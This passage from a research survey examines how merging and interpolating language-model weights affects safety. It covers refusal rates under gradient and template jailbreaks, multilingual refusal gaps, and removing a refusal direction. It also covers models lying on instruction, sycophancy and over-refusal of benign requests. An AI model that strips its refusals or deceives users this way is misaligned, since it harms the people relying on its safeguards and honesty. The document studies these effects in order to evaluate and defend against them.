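| Llama, uncensored | Plain | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| | Gradient attack | 22 | 30 | – | 34 | – | 34 |
| Mistral, mathematics | Plain | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| | Gradient attack | 50 | 58 | – | 54 | – | 56 |
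| Mistral, uncensored | Plain | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| | Gradient attack | 50 | 66 | – | 68 | – | 60 |

### The sweep as an interpolation experiment

Each row follows a straight path from an aligned model to a version fine-tuned or edited from it, as in set-up (b). On the uncensored paths, refusals of plain requests disappear gradually. Qwen measures 46.0% at λ = 0.6, close to the 44.0% given by a straight line between its endpoints. Llama does better than its line, with 30.7% instead of 38.6%. Neither curve has the sudden edge of a safety basin, but 400 requests that each flip at a different λ would also produce a smooth curve.

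Mistral's results after mathematics fine-tuning are discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a model by averaging. The original Mistral is weakly aligned and answered 48.3% of the plain requests. Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics raised that to 65.2%. Merging with the original at λ = 0.6 reversed almost none of this 16.9-point increase, and λ = 0.4 reversed only 3.2 points. Only λ = 0.2, which keeps just a fifth of the mathematics update, removed most of the damage. Farn and colleagues got much better repairs, but their original models refused nearly all the plain requests in AdvBench.

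The attacked rows need more caution because each request is worth 2 points. If two models have ASRs p₁ and p₂ on n requests each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly

1.96·√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The original Qwen (48%) and its mathematics merge at λ = 0.6 (28%) differ by 20 points, just over the 19-point margin of error for that comparison. The three Qwen mathematics scores (38%, 28% and 36%) are too close to distinguish, so the apparent dip in the middle needs no explanation. Reducing the margin to 5 points for rates near 30% would take about 650 requests per model. Comparing the models request by request would help, since they were all given the same 50, but Ma and colleagues mostly used such paired tests to compare a model's answers to plain requests with its answers under attack.

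Some rates of harmful answers are lower under attack than for plain requests. The fully uncensored Qwen gave harmful answers to 66% of the 50 requests when asked plainly and 58% under attack. A real attacker could always use the plain request instead, so the higher figure is the better estimate of the danger.

### Whether merging causes the weakness

Ma and colleagues' main finding is that static scores don't predict adaptive ones. On the 50 requests, the original Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe when asked plainly, with ASRs of 24% and 20%. Under the gradient attack, Qwen's rate doubled to 48%, while Llama's rose only to 22%. Their mathematics merges differed in the same way, with rates of 28–38% for Qwen and at most 12% for Llama.

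The gap between Qwen's plain and attacked answers is too large to be chance. At λ = 0.6, the mathematics merge refused eight requests when asked plainly but complied with them under attack, and no requests changed in the other direction. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008. (The overall rates imply nine changes, so the judges may have scored one answer differently in the two analyses.) Across Qwen's mathematics merges, the average gap was 17 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 25. Running the search five times as long raised the attack's success rate on Qwen to 40% but left it at 12% on Llama. An attack that uses a second language model succeeded less often overall, but also worked better on Qwen (16%) than on Llama (8%).

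Under the same attack, Qwen's mathematics merges did no worse than the original, so the results above don't show that merging weakened Qwen. Ma and colleagues extended the comparison to three more aligned models and added their attack with six jailbreak templates. The table shows the ASR in percent, first for the original and then for the mathematics merge at λ = 0.6.

| Aligned model | Plain | Template attack | Gradient attack |
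|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 → 10.0 | 76 → 70 | 48 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 → 14 | 54 → 70 | 20 → 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 → 2 | 64 → 60 | 0 → 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 → 14 | 16 → 14 | 28 → 32 |

Gemma was the safest of the six models on plain requests, but template jailbreaks succeeded against it 64% of the time before merging and 60% after. The only large increase after merging was 16 points, for the larger Qwen under the template attack. That increase is within the margin of error for 50 requests, and the same model's result under the gradient attack moved in the opposite direction.

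Ma and colleagues hypothesized that merging wears away the deeper part of a model's alignment but leaves the shallow refusals in its first few words. They concluded that merged models often inherit their weakness instead. They had decided in advance to make the gap between static and adaptive scores their main finding only if it averaged more than 15 points, with an interval that excluded 10. The gap varied too much between models, so they reported the narrower finding and said they were departing from their rule.

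One fixed template, used alone, broke Qwen's mathematics merge 74% of the time, slightly more often than the full set of six templates did. A developer could therefore have found this weakness with a static test that included a well-known jailbreak wording as well as plain requests. Adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses, since Gemma would have looked almost invulnerable if it had been tested with the gradient attack alone.

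Merging can create a weakness to jailbreaks when the other model has lost its refusals. Merging Phi-4-mini with its uncensored version at λ = 0.6 raised the ASR with jailbreak templates from 16% to 72%, far more than chance could explain with 50 requests. The ASR on plain requests rose from 12% to 42%, so a static test would have caught the problem but understated it. On Gemma, the same kind of merge raised the plain ASR from 2% to 14%, while the template ASR changed little (64% before, 58% after).

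### The apparent gain in safety

In the static test, adding mathematics roughly halved the share of plain harmful requests that Qwen and Llama answered. Ma and colleagues traced most of this effect to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, which made up 13 of the 50 requests in the adaptive test. Under HarmBench's rule, an answer to such a request is harmful only if it reproduces the protected text almost word for word. None of the answers that Ma and colleagues rechecked did, but their two judges had flagged 21% of them, presumably because a model that makes up song lyrics on request still appears to comply. If training on mathematics makes a model attempt fewer lyrics, its ASR falls without any gain in safety.

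Without the copyright requests, the average gap between the plain and attacked scores of Qwen's mathematics merges grows from 17 to 25 points, which strengthens the main finding. The comparison between merge and original becomes less certain. Ma and colleagues think the same artifact explains most of the merges' lower scores under attack. If so, Qwen's fall from 48% to 28% isn't evidence that merging protects the model, and might even hide some harm. In the most extreme case, the judges would have flagged all 13 copyright answers from the attacked original and none from the merge. Of the other 37 requests, they would then have flagged 11 (30%) for the original and 14 (38%) for the merge. The truth is probably less extreme, but a comparison without the copyright requests would be more convincing.

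### Projecting out the unsafe directions

Ma and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful part of a task vector before merging. They subtracted a refusal-removed copy of each aligned model from the original and, in every layer, kept the main directions of the difference as a "safety subspace". If P picks out the part of a vector that lies in this subspace, their method, SubSafe-Merge, computes

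θ_merged = θ_aligned + λ(τ − Pτ)

Suppose the subspace is the first axis and τ is (3, 4). The method then adds only λ·(0, 4). The overlap, the share of τ's squared length that the projection removes, is 9/25 = 0.36.

The uncensored vectors had an overlap of about 0.99, compared with about 0.001 for vectors trained on mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law. With the uncensored vector at λ = 0.6, projection lowered Qwen's plain ASR from 46.0% to 18.2% and its attacked ASR from 54% to 36%. Llama's plain ASR fell from 30.7% to 18.0% and its attacked ASR from 34% to 16%. Both models kept their mathematical ability.

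These repairs are less impressive than they look. The uncensored models were made with the same editing recipe as the copies that defined the subspace, so a high overlap was partly to be expected. And if the projection removes 99% of a vector's squared length, the repaired model is almost exactly the original aligned model, so it is bound to be about as safe and as good at mathematics.

The method failed on most of the harder cases. One public version of Qwen had lost its refusals through further training, yet its overlap was only 0.001, as low as a mathematics model's. Merging it in raised the plain ASR to 47% and the attacked ASR to 62%, and projection lowered these only to 45% and 60%. For another version, with an overlap of 0.32, projection cut the plain rate from 62% to 42% but didn't improve the attacked rate (50% before, 54% after). Of the six public uncensored versions of Qwen that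 Ma and colleagues checked, five answered between 42% and 68% of plain harmful requests, but only one of those five had an overlap above 0.32, so a low overlap doesn't show that a model is safe to merge.

Refusal does depend on something in the subspace. Deleting the subspace's strongest direction from the original Qwen raised the plain ASR from 20% to 64% and left mathematics and general knowledge nearly intact. But training can evidently weaken refusals without changing that direction. This fits the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, who did not find a separate set of safety directions in alignment updates.

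Projection also can't make a model safer than its original. Jailbreak templates broke Qwen 76% of the time both before merging and after projection. On Mistral, projection brought the success rate of plain requests back to 48%, but attacks still succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 50% on the original model. A method modeled on SafeMERGE, which drops whole layers of the update, seemed to protect Qwen better against the gradient attack (24% success, against 36% with projection), but templates still broke it 74% of the time. Ma and colleagues suspect that dropping the layers only made the gradient search harder to run.

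### Averaging a hardened model with its original

Averaging can also reduce the side effects of safety training. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep giving their original safe answers while small random disturbances altered their internal activations. After 20 training steps, they averaged each trained model with its original to protect general ability. Here λ is the trained model's share of the average, and they chose the largest value up to 0.5 that kept accuracy on common-sense questions within 5 points of the original's.

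The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after the procedure. The disturbance test alters activations in the most fragile layer and its neighbors, and the other two tests use plain harmful requests.

| Aligned model | λ | Disturbance test | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 57 → 22 | 21.4 → 18.3 | 19.7 → 16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5 | 29 → 9 | 7.4 → 1.9 | 62.8 → 15.7 |
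| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 35 → 28 | 45.5 → 44.5 | 37.1 → 33.4 |

All the scores improved, and the model with only a tenth of the hardened weights gained least on the disturbance test. Dilution would explain this, but a comparison of three different models isn't enough to establish it. Gu and colleagues give no scores for the hardened models before averaging, so any loss from averaging is unknown.

The absolute levels look unreliable. Farn and colleagues measured 9.1% for the same Qwen on HEx-PHI, against 62.8% here, and the judge that Gu and colleagues used matched human labels on only 79 of 100 answers. They also didn't test the averaged models on jailbreak prompts. Resistance to internal disturbances may help against jailbreaks, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

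### Harmful requests in other languages

Language is a good test of a natural shift, because developers do most of their safety training in English.

Even before merging, aligned models refuse less often in some languages than in others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and tested three of the SkillSafe-Bench models on them. The table shows the percentage of requests each model didn't refuse.

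| Aligned model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Of these three models, Llama resisted jailbreaks best in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it did worst in Korean and Yoruba. Gemma did best in both languages, even though jailbreak templates worked on it 64% of the time. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't guarantee resistance to a natural shift, such as a change of language.

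*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to languages with even less training text. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, since an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. In Belarusian, about 16% of the answers were actually harmful.

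Ivanova also found that the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests much less clearly in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba than in English. If refusals in these languages have a narrower margin, averaging toward a model that refuses less should remove them before it removes refusals in English, just as it removed refusals of disguised requests first in the toy scores.

Newer models vary widely in how their refusals differ between English and other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to the original English requests but answered 13.7% of the translated ones. Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% in both cases. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). English scores therefore predict refusal in other languages about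 as poorly as plain requests predict resistance to jailbreaks. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on multilingual safety examples, however, refusals improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it covered.

The closest merging experiment combines two models fine-tuned from the same aligned model. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on instructions in one language to make a "language expert", and another copy on 2,000 English safety examples to make a "safety expert". For each block of the network, their method takes the version from whichever expert changed it more, relative to that expert's other changes, and averages the two versions when the difference is small. They compared this method with plain task arithmetic.

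The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. It leaves out Swahili, for which the two automatic judges rated 15% and 56% of the original Llama's answers unsafe.

| Model and language | Original | Language expert | Safety expert | Task arithmetic | Block by block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 12.4 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 22.3 |
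| Llama-3.1-8B, Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 24.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 11.0 | 40.1 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bengali | 17.0 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Telugu | 33.5 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 36.2 | 33.7 |

With one small exception, every merge's safety falls between that of its two experts. English safety training carried over well to Korean, so the merges gained much of that benefit. It didn't make Qwen3 safer in Telugu, and the merges there were no safer than the original model. This supports the view that the other model determines the outcome, since a safety expert can contribute refusals only in languages where it already refuses.

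For Bengali, Shin and Hwang also varied the safety expert's share of the averaged blocks. As the share rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 24.8% to 22.3% to 21.0%, while Qwen3's fell from 16.8% to 14.6% and then rose to 19.1%. This is a very partial λ sweep, since it has only three points and many blocks were left out of the averaging.

An older experiment in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* averaged all the weights of a general model and a safety model, but the safety training had covered all six test languages, so none of them was new. The results still differed greatly by language. The merged model kept about half of the safety model's advantage over the general model in French, a fifth in Spanish and none in English. In Hindi, it was safer than both original models.

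No one appears to have run the simplest test, which is to interpolate between an aligned model and its pretrained or downstream version and measure refusal at each λ in languages that safety training neglected. *BYOL* (2026) came close. It merged Gemma-3 with versions trained on Chichewa and Māori, and the Chichewa score rose from 36.9 with no language expert in the mixture to 51.7 at λ = 0.7. But it tested bias and toxicity only in English, where the merges closely matched the original Gemma. Those tests can't show whether better Chichewa helps a model recognize harmful requests or makes its harmful answers more useful.

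## Whether honesty and judgment of harm follow refusal

Nearly all the merging tests so far measure refusal. The few tests of other behaviors suggest that merging affects the rest of a model's good behavior differently from refusal. In one experiment, an averaged model kept most of its refusals but almost completely stopped grading how harmful a request was. Honesty is harder to assess because the word covers several behaviors, and researchers have hardly tested any of them in models interpolated between two others.

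### A merge that refuses but doesn't grade

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (July 2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, an aligned model with a billion weights. They trained one copy, the grader, to sort medical prompts, including some disguised by rewording or role-play, into four levels of harm, and the other, the refuser, to turn down jailbreaks. Both runs changed all the weights and used the same settings, but the grader had about 9,000 examples and the refuser 262,000. They then merged the two models in equal proportions by four methods. The table shows the results in percent.

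| Model | Prompts graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Benign requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Straight average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The straight average refused 92% as many jailbreaks as the refuser but graded only a sixth as many prompts correctly as the grader.

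Random guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so the averaged model's score of 12.7% probably means it often gave no grade. The same is probably true of the original Gemma, which scored 0.3%. A model that refuses a medical prompt gets no credit for grading it, even if its activations still encode how harmful the prompt is. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that can no longer judge harm from one that no longer expresses its judgment. The grader's 0.8% on jailbreaks is probably misleading too, because a model that replies to a jailbreak with a harm level hasn't refused, but it hasn't helped the attacker either.

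The merges also inherited over-refusal. The original Gemma refused 7.1% of benign requests, the refuser 26.2% and the straight average 19.0%. The DARE-TIES merge refused 27.1%, slightly more than the refuser.

### Whether the larger update wins

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the sizes of the two task vectors. The refuser's vector was four to five times as long as the grader's in every layer. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't change the weights in opposite directions. TIES favors larger changes, and it kept the refuser's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

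Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a formula for the general case. If two task vectors are perpendicular and the first is δ times as long as the second, their sum has these cosine similarities with the two vectors:

with the first: δ / √(1 + δ²)

with the second: 1 / √(1 + δ²)

If the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the grading vector, δ is 0.22, and the merged update has a similarity of 0.22 with grading and 0.98 with refusal. Yoshida and colleagues saw the practical effect in CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made a task vector five to seven times as long. When one of the eight models had such a vector, average accuracy after a TIES merge fell from 74.0% to 59.1%.

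The formula describes only the direction of the merged update, though. A straight average keeps exactly half of the grading vector, however long the refusal vector is. If size explains the result, it must be because the refusal update has a stronger effect on the same answers. That is plausible here, since the grader learned to label harmful medical prompts and the refuser learned to turn them down, and a model can't easily do both. But half of the grading update might be too little to produce grades even without the refusal update. Averaging the grader with the original Gemma would distinguish the two explanations.

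Choudhary and colleagues did test the role of the data, by retraining the refuser on 9,000 examples and repeating the merges.

| Model, matched data | Prompts graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Benign requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Straight average | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

Grading didn't recover under the straight average or TIES. It improved under DARE-TIES, but that merge lost most of its refusals. These results only partly support the size explanation. The retraining made weight changes above 0.002 about 40 times rarer, but the refuser's vector may still have been longer, since counting extreme changes doesn't measure a vector's length. The new refuser was also weaker to begin with. Choudhary and colleagues say the missing test is to merge the original pair after rescaling their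 vectors to the same length.

They also looked for the damage in the model's 104 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. In the first experiment, 82% of the heads necessary only in the refuser were still necessary after straight averaging, compared with 43% of those necessary only in the grader. With matched data this imbalance largely disappeared, but grading was still poor.

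Rescaling may not be enough to fix a merge. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports that shrinking every task vector to the length of the shortest one doesn't seem to work well. Yoshida and colleagues had more success by shrinking the long vector and then training the shrunken model to imitate the original on unlabeled images, which raised the TIES merge from 59.1% back to 73.1%.

Refusal is not always the larger update. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that training on example answers produced a task vector about 30 times as long as the one from reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and warns against treating the shorter vector as less important. If a developer taught refusal through a light round of reinforcement learning and then merged the model with a heavily trained specialist, refusal could be the behavior that disappears.

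### Calibration and honesty

Hu and colleagues showed that averaging toward the pretrained model improves calibration, meaning that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. This does not by itself make the model more honest, because honesty depends on whether a model says what it believes, even when the belief is wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone else believe it. They test for lies by first pressuring a model to say something false, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement, and then asking it neutral questions to establish what it believes.

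A well-calibrated model can still be dishonest. If a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to a set of exam questions, and 70% of them are right, its calibration is perfect. But it might still follow an employer's instruction to tell customers that a product is safe when it believes otherwise. Conversely, an overconfident model may sincerely give its best answer every time. Hu and colleagues computed calibration from plain test questions, where the model had no incentive to lie, so their results don't show whether averaging changes how often a model would lie if it had one.

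Accuracy is a poor substitute for honesty too. Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models available by early 2025, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. They argue that popular truthfulness tests mostly measure accuracy. This limits what some merging studies can show about honesty. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) tests averaged checkpoints on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and combines the result with a toxicity score. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* merges models fine-tuned separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but describes honesty as avoiding hallucinations and misinformation, which depends partly on what a model knows.

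Truthfulness may survive averaging better than refusal does. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activations is similar before and after alignment training. If both models represent truth in much the same way, their average may keep that representation, as it keeps other things they share. This would not ensure honesty, because a model can represent the truth and still say something false.

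Calibrating models before merging can even make the merged model less accurate. When Yoshida and colleagues trained their image models to be less confident, the accuracy of a task-arithmetic merge fell from 70.4% to 51.0%. They recommend merging overconfident models and then calibrating the result.

### Admitting ignorance

Honesty includes saying "I don't know" when that is true, and fine-tuning can weaken this habit. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, and the model then invented answers to unanswerable questions more often. But a simple classifier trained on the original model's activations could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model apparently still represented the distinction but stopped expressing it. The same may have happened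 to harm grading in the merged Gemma.

Their repair returns about a fifth of the model's parameters to their values before fine-tuning. It picks neurons that matter for honest answers but not for the new task, in the layers where fine-tuning changed such neurons most. A second step adjusts the restored weights to work with the ones that stayed fine-tuned. In interpolation terms, the first step sets λ to 0 for the chosen neurons and leaves it at 1 for the others.

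The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The F1 score measures how well a model identifies unanswerable questions. The refusal gap is the share of unanswerable questions a model declines minus the share of answerable questions it declines.

| Model | F1 score | Refusal gap | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Random neurons restored | 54.2 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
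| Chosen neurons restored | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.4 |
| Chosen neurons restored and adjusted | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

The F1 score overstates the third model's performance, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question scores 67 on an evenly split test. The refusal gap corrects for this. Restoring the chosen neurons widened the gap by only 2 points, and the adjustment added nearly 10 more. After medical fine-tuning, restoration alone widened the gap more, from 34.6 to 41.8.

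Restoring a random fifth of the neurons gives each weight, on average, the value it would have at λ = 0.8. This restoration narrowed the refusal gap, which suggests that light averaging with the aligned original might do little for this kind of honesty. However, Shi and colleagues didn't test a plain average, and heavier averaging might work better.

### Lying when told to

Models that answer a question correctly will often answer it falsely if the prompt tells them to deceive. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, reduced this with an edit that needs no second model. They ran 25 general-knowledge questions through a model, once with instructions to lie and once with instructions to tell the truth (for some models they used true-or-false statements as well or instead). They found the weights that contributed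 much more when the model was told to lie, and weakened, deleted or reversed the top 4% in each matrix.

On LIARS' BENCH, where a system prompt tells the model to deceive the user, the edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of honest answers from 31.0% to 87.7%. Across five models, the mean of the individual scores rose from about 63% to 87%, although the paper's summary row gives 84.9% after the edit.

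They also tested the edit on unfamiliar prompts, building it from one of seven prompt formats and trying it on the others with new facts and wording. In exchanges of a single question and answer, four models answered honestly 95.8% of the time on average with the edit and 65.3% without it. In conversations of several turns, honesty rose from 21.4% to 90.3% on Llama and from 60.7% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 68.0% to 66.2% on Phi-4-mini and from 58.4% to 51.3% on Falcon3-3B. The edit had no effect when a model lied because of an incentive rather than an instruction.

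Some of the gain in honesty seems to come from reduced obedience. The edit made four models 8 to 29 points less willing to produce false statements for legitimate purposes, such as fiction. A separate edit against sexist answers, built without any prompts about lying, also made Llama more honest when told to lie. Reduced obedience could also be mistaken for honesty in a test of interpolation. Moving Gemma-3-12B's weights halfway toward those of its pretrained version made it much worse at following instructions, so such a merge might tell fewer lies on request only because it follows fewer instructions of any kind.

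A related property is whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) merged fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B aimed at different measures of this property. One measure tests whether the answer changes when the reasoning is cut short. The best merge scored 0.190 on this measure, compared with 0.108 and 0.116 for its two component models and 0.097 for the original model. The same merge did slightly worse than the original on a measure based on paraphrasing.

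### Telling users what they want to hear

A sycophantic model drops a correct answer because the user favors a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured this in 13 models from five families, from pretrained versions to released assistants. For each multiple-choice question, they compared the log-probabilities of the model's own answer and a wrong alternative:

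lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The "push" of a remark such as "I think the answer is B" is how much it reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

They found that trusting claims in the prompt and giving in to a user's doubts have different origins. Pretrained models already give weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Alignment training mostly preserves this ranking of sources but greatly increases the models' preference for their own answers, so aligned models switch less often. Giving in to a user's doubts comes mainly from alignment training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the released assistants dropped more than half of the correct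 answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

Interpolating toward the pretrained model could therefore make a model less sycophantic in one way and more so in another. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the pretrained model has a lead of 1 and a remark in the prompt pushes it by 1.5, while the aligned model has a lead of 6 and a push of 4. If both quantities change in a straight line, the merge keeps its answer when

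1 + 5λ > 1.5 + 2.5λ, which means λ > 0.2

If a correct answer's lead over the alternatives is too small, the model changes its answer in response to a remark that disputes it, even though the model may have become better at withstanding challenges in conversation. Lower confidence improves calibration in an overconfident model but also shrinks this lead.

In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traced sycophancy to one matrix in a single layer in ten of eleven models. Shrinking the strongest direction in that matrix steadily lowered the rate of sycophantic answers, and enlarging it raised the rate. Editing weights to reduce sycophancy may also make a model worse at learning from good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy relies on some of the same weights as ordinary updating on information in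 the prompt.

Task vectors offer another route. Ilharco and colleagues' subtraction method inspired a similar edit against invented content in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (2023), which subtracts the vector of a model trained on hallucinated summaries. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger train two small fine-tunes, one toward a behavior and one toward its opposite, and add a multiple of their difference to the model:

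θ_new = θ + k·(θ_toward − θ_away)

Subtracting one fine-tune's weight changes from the other's cancels the changes they share, such as learning the format of the answers. Fierro and Roger applied this method to sycophancy and found that weight edits often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than activation edits. But k measures movement along a direction built for steering, so varying k doesn't show what happens between a pretrained model and its aligned version.

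### Which behaviors have a full sweep

Researchers have run detailed λ sweeps for calibration and for refusal of plain requests, but no one appears to have run one for honesty in any of the senses above.

| Behavior | Closest experiment | Intermediate mixtures tested |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and instruction-following | Pretrained to aligned (Hu and colleagues) | 9 |
| Labeling hateful statements | Pretrained to aligned (Hu and colleagues) | 9 |
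| Refusing plain harmful requests | Aligned to fine-tuned (Ma and colleagues) | 4 |
| Refusing under a gradient attack | Aligned to fine-tuned (Ma and colleagues) | 2 |
| Broad misalignment | Two adapters (Zhou and Rodolà) | 7 |
| Grading harm | Two fine-tunes (Choudhary and colleagues) | 1 |
| Admitting ignorance | Restoring chosen neurons (Shi and colleagues) | None |
| Lying on instruction | Rescaling chosen weights (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues) | None |
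| Sycophancy | Successive training stages (Yao, Parihar and colleagues) | None |

Knowing how the two original models behave doesn't fill these gaps. In the Tülu-3 family, the model gave in to a bare challenge most often after the first stage of alignment training, and preference training then lowered the rate. The rate could likewise rise and then fall along the straight line between the pretrained model's weights and the final model's.
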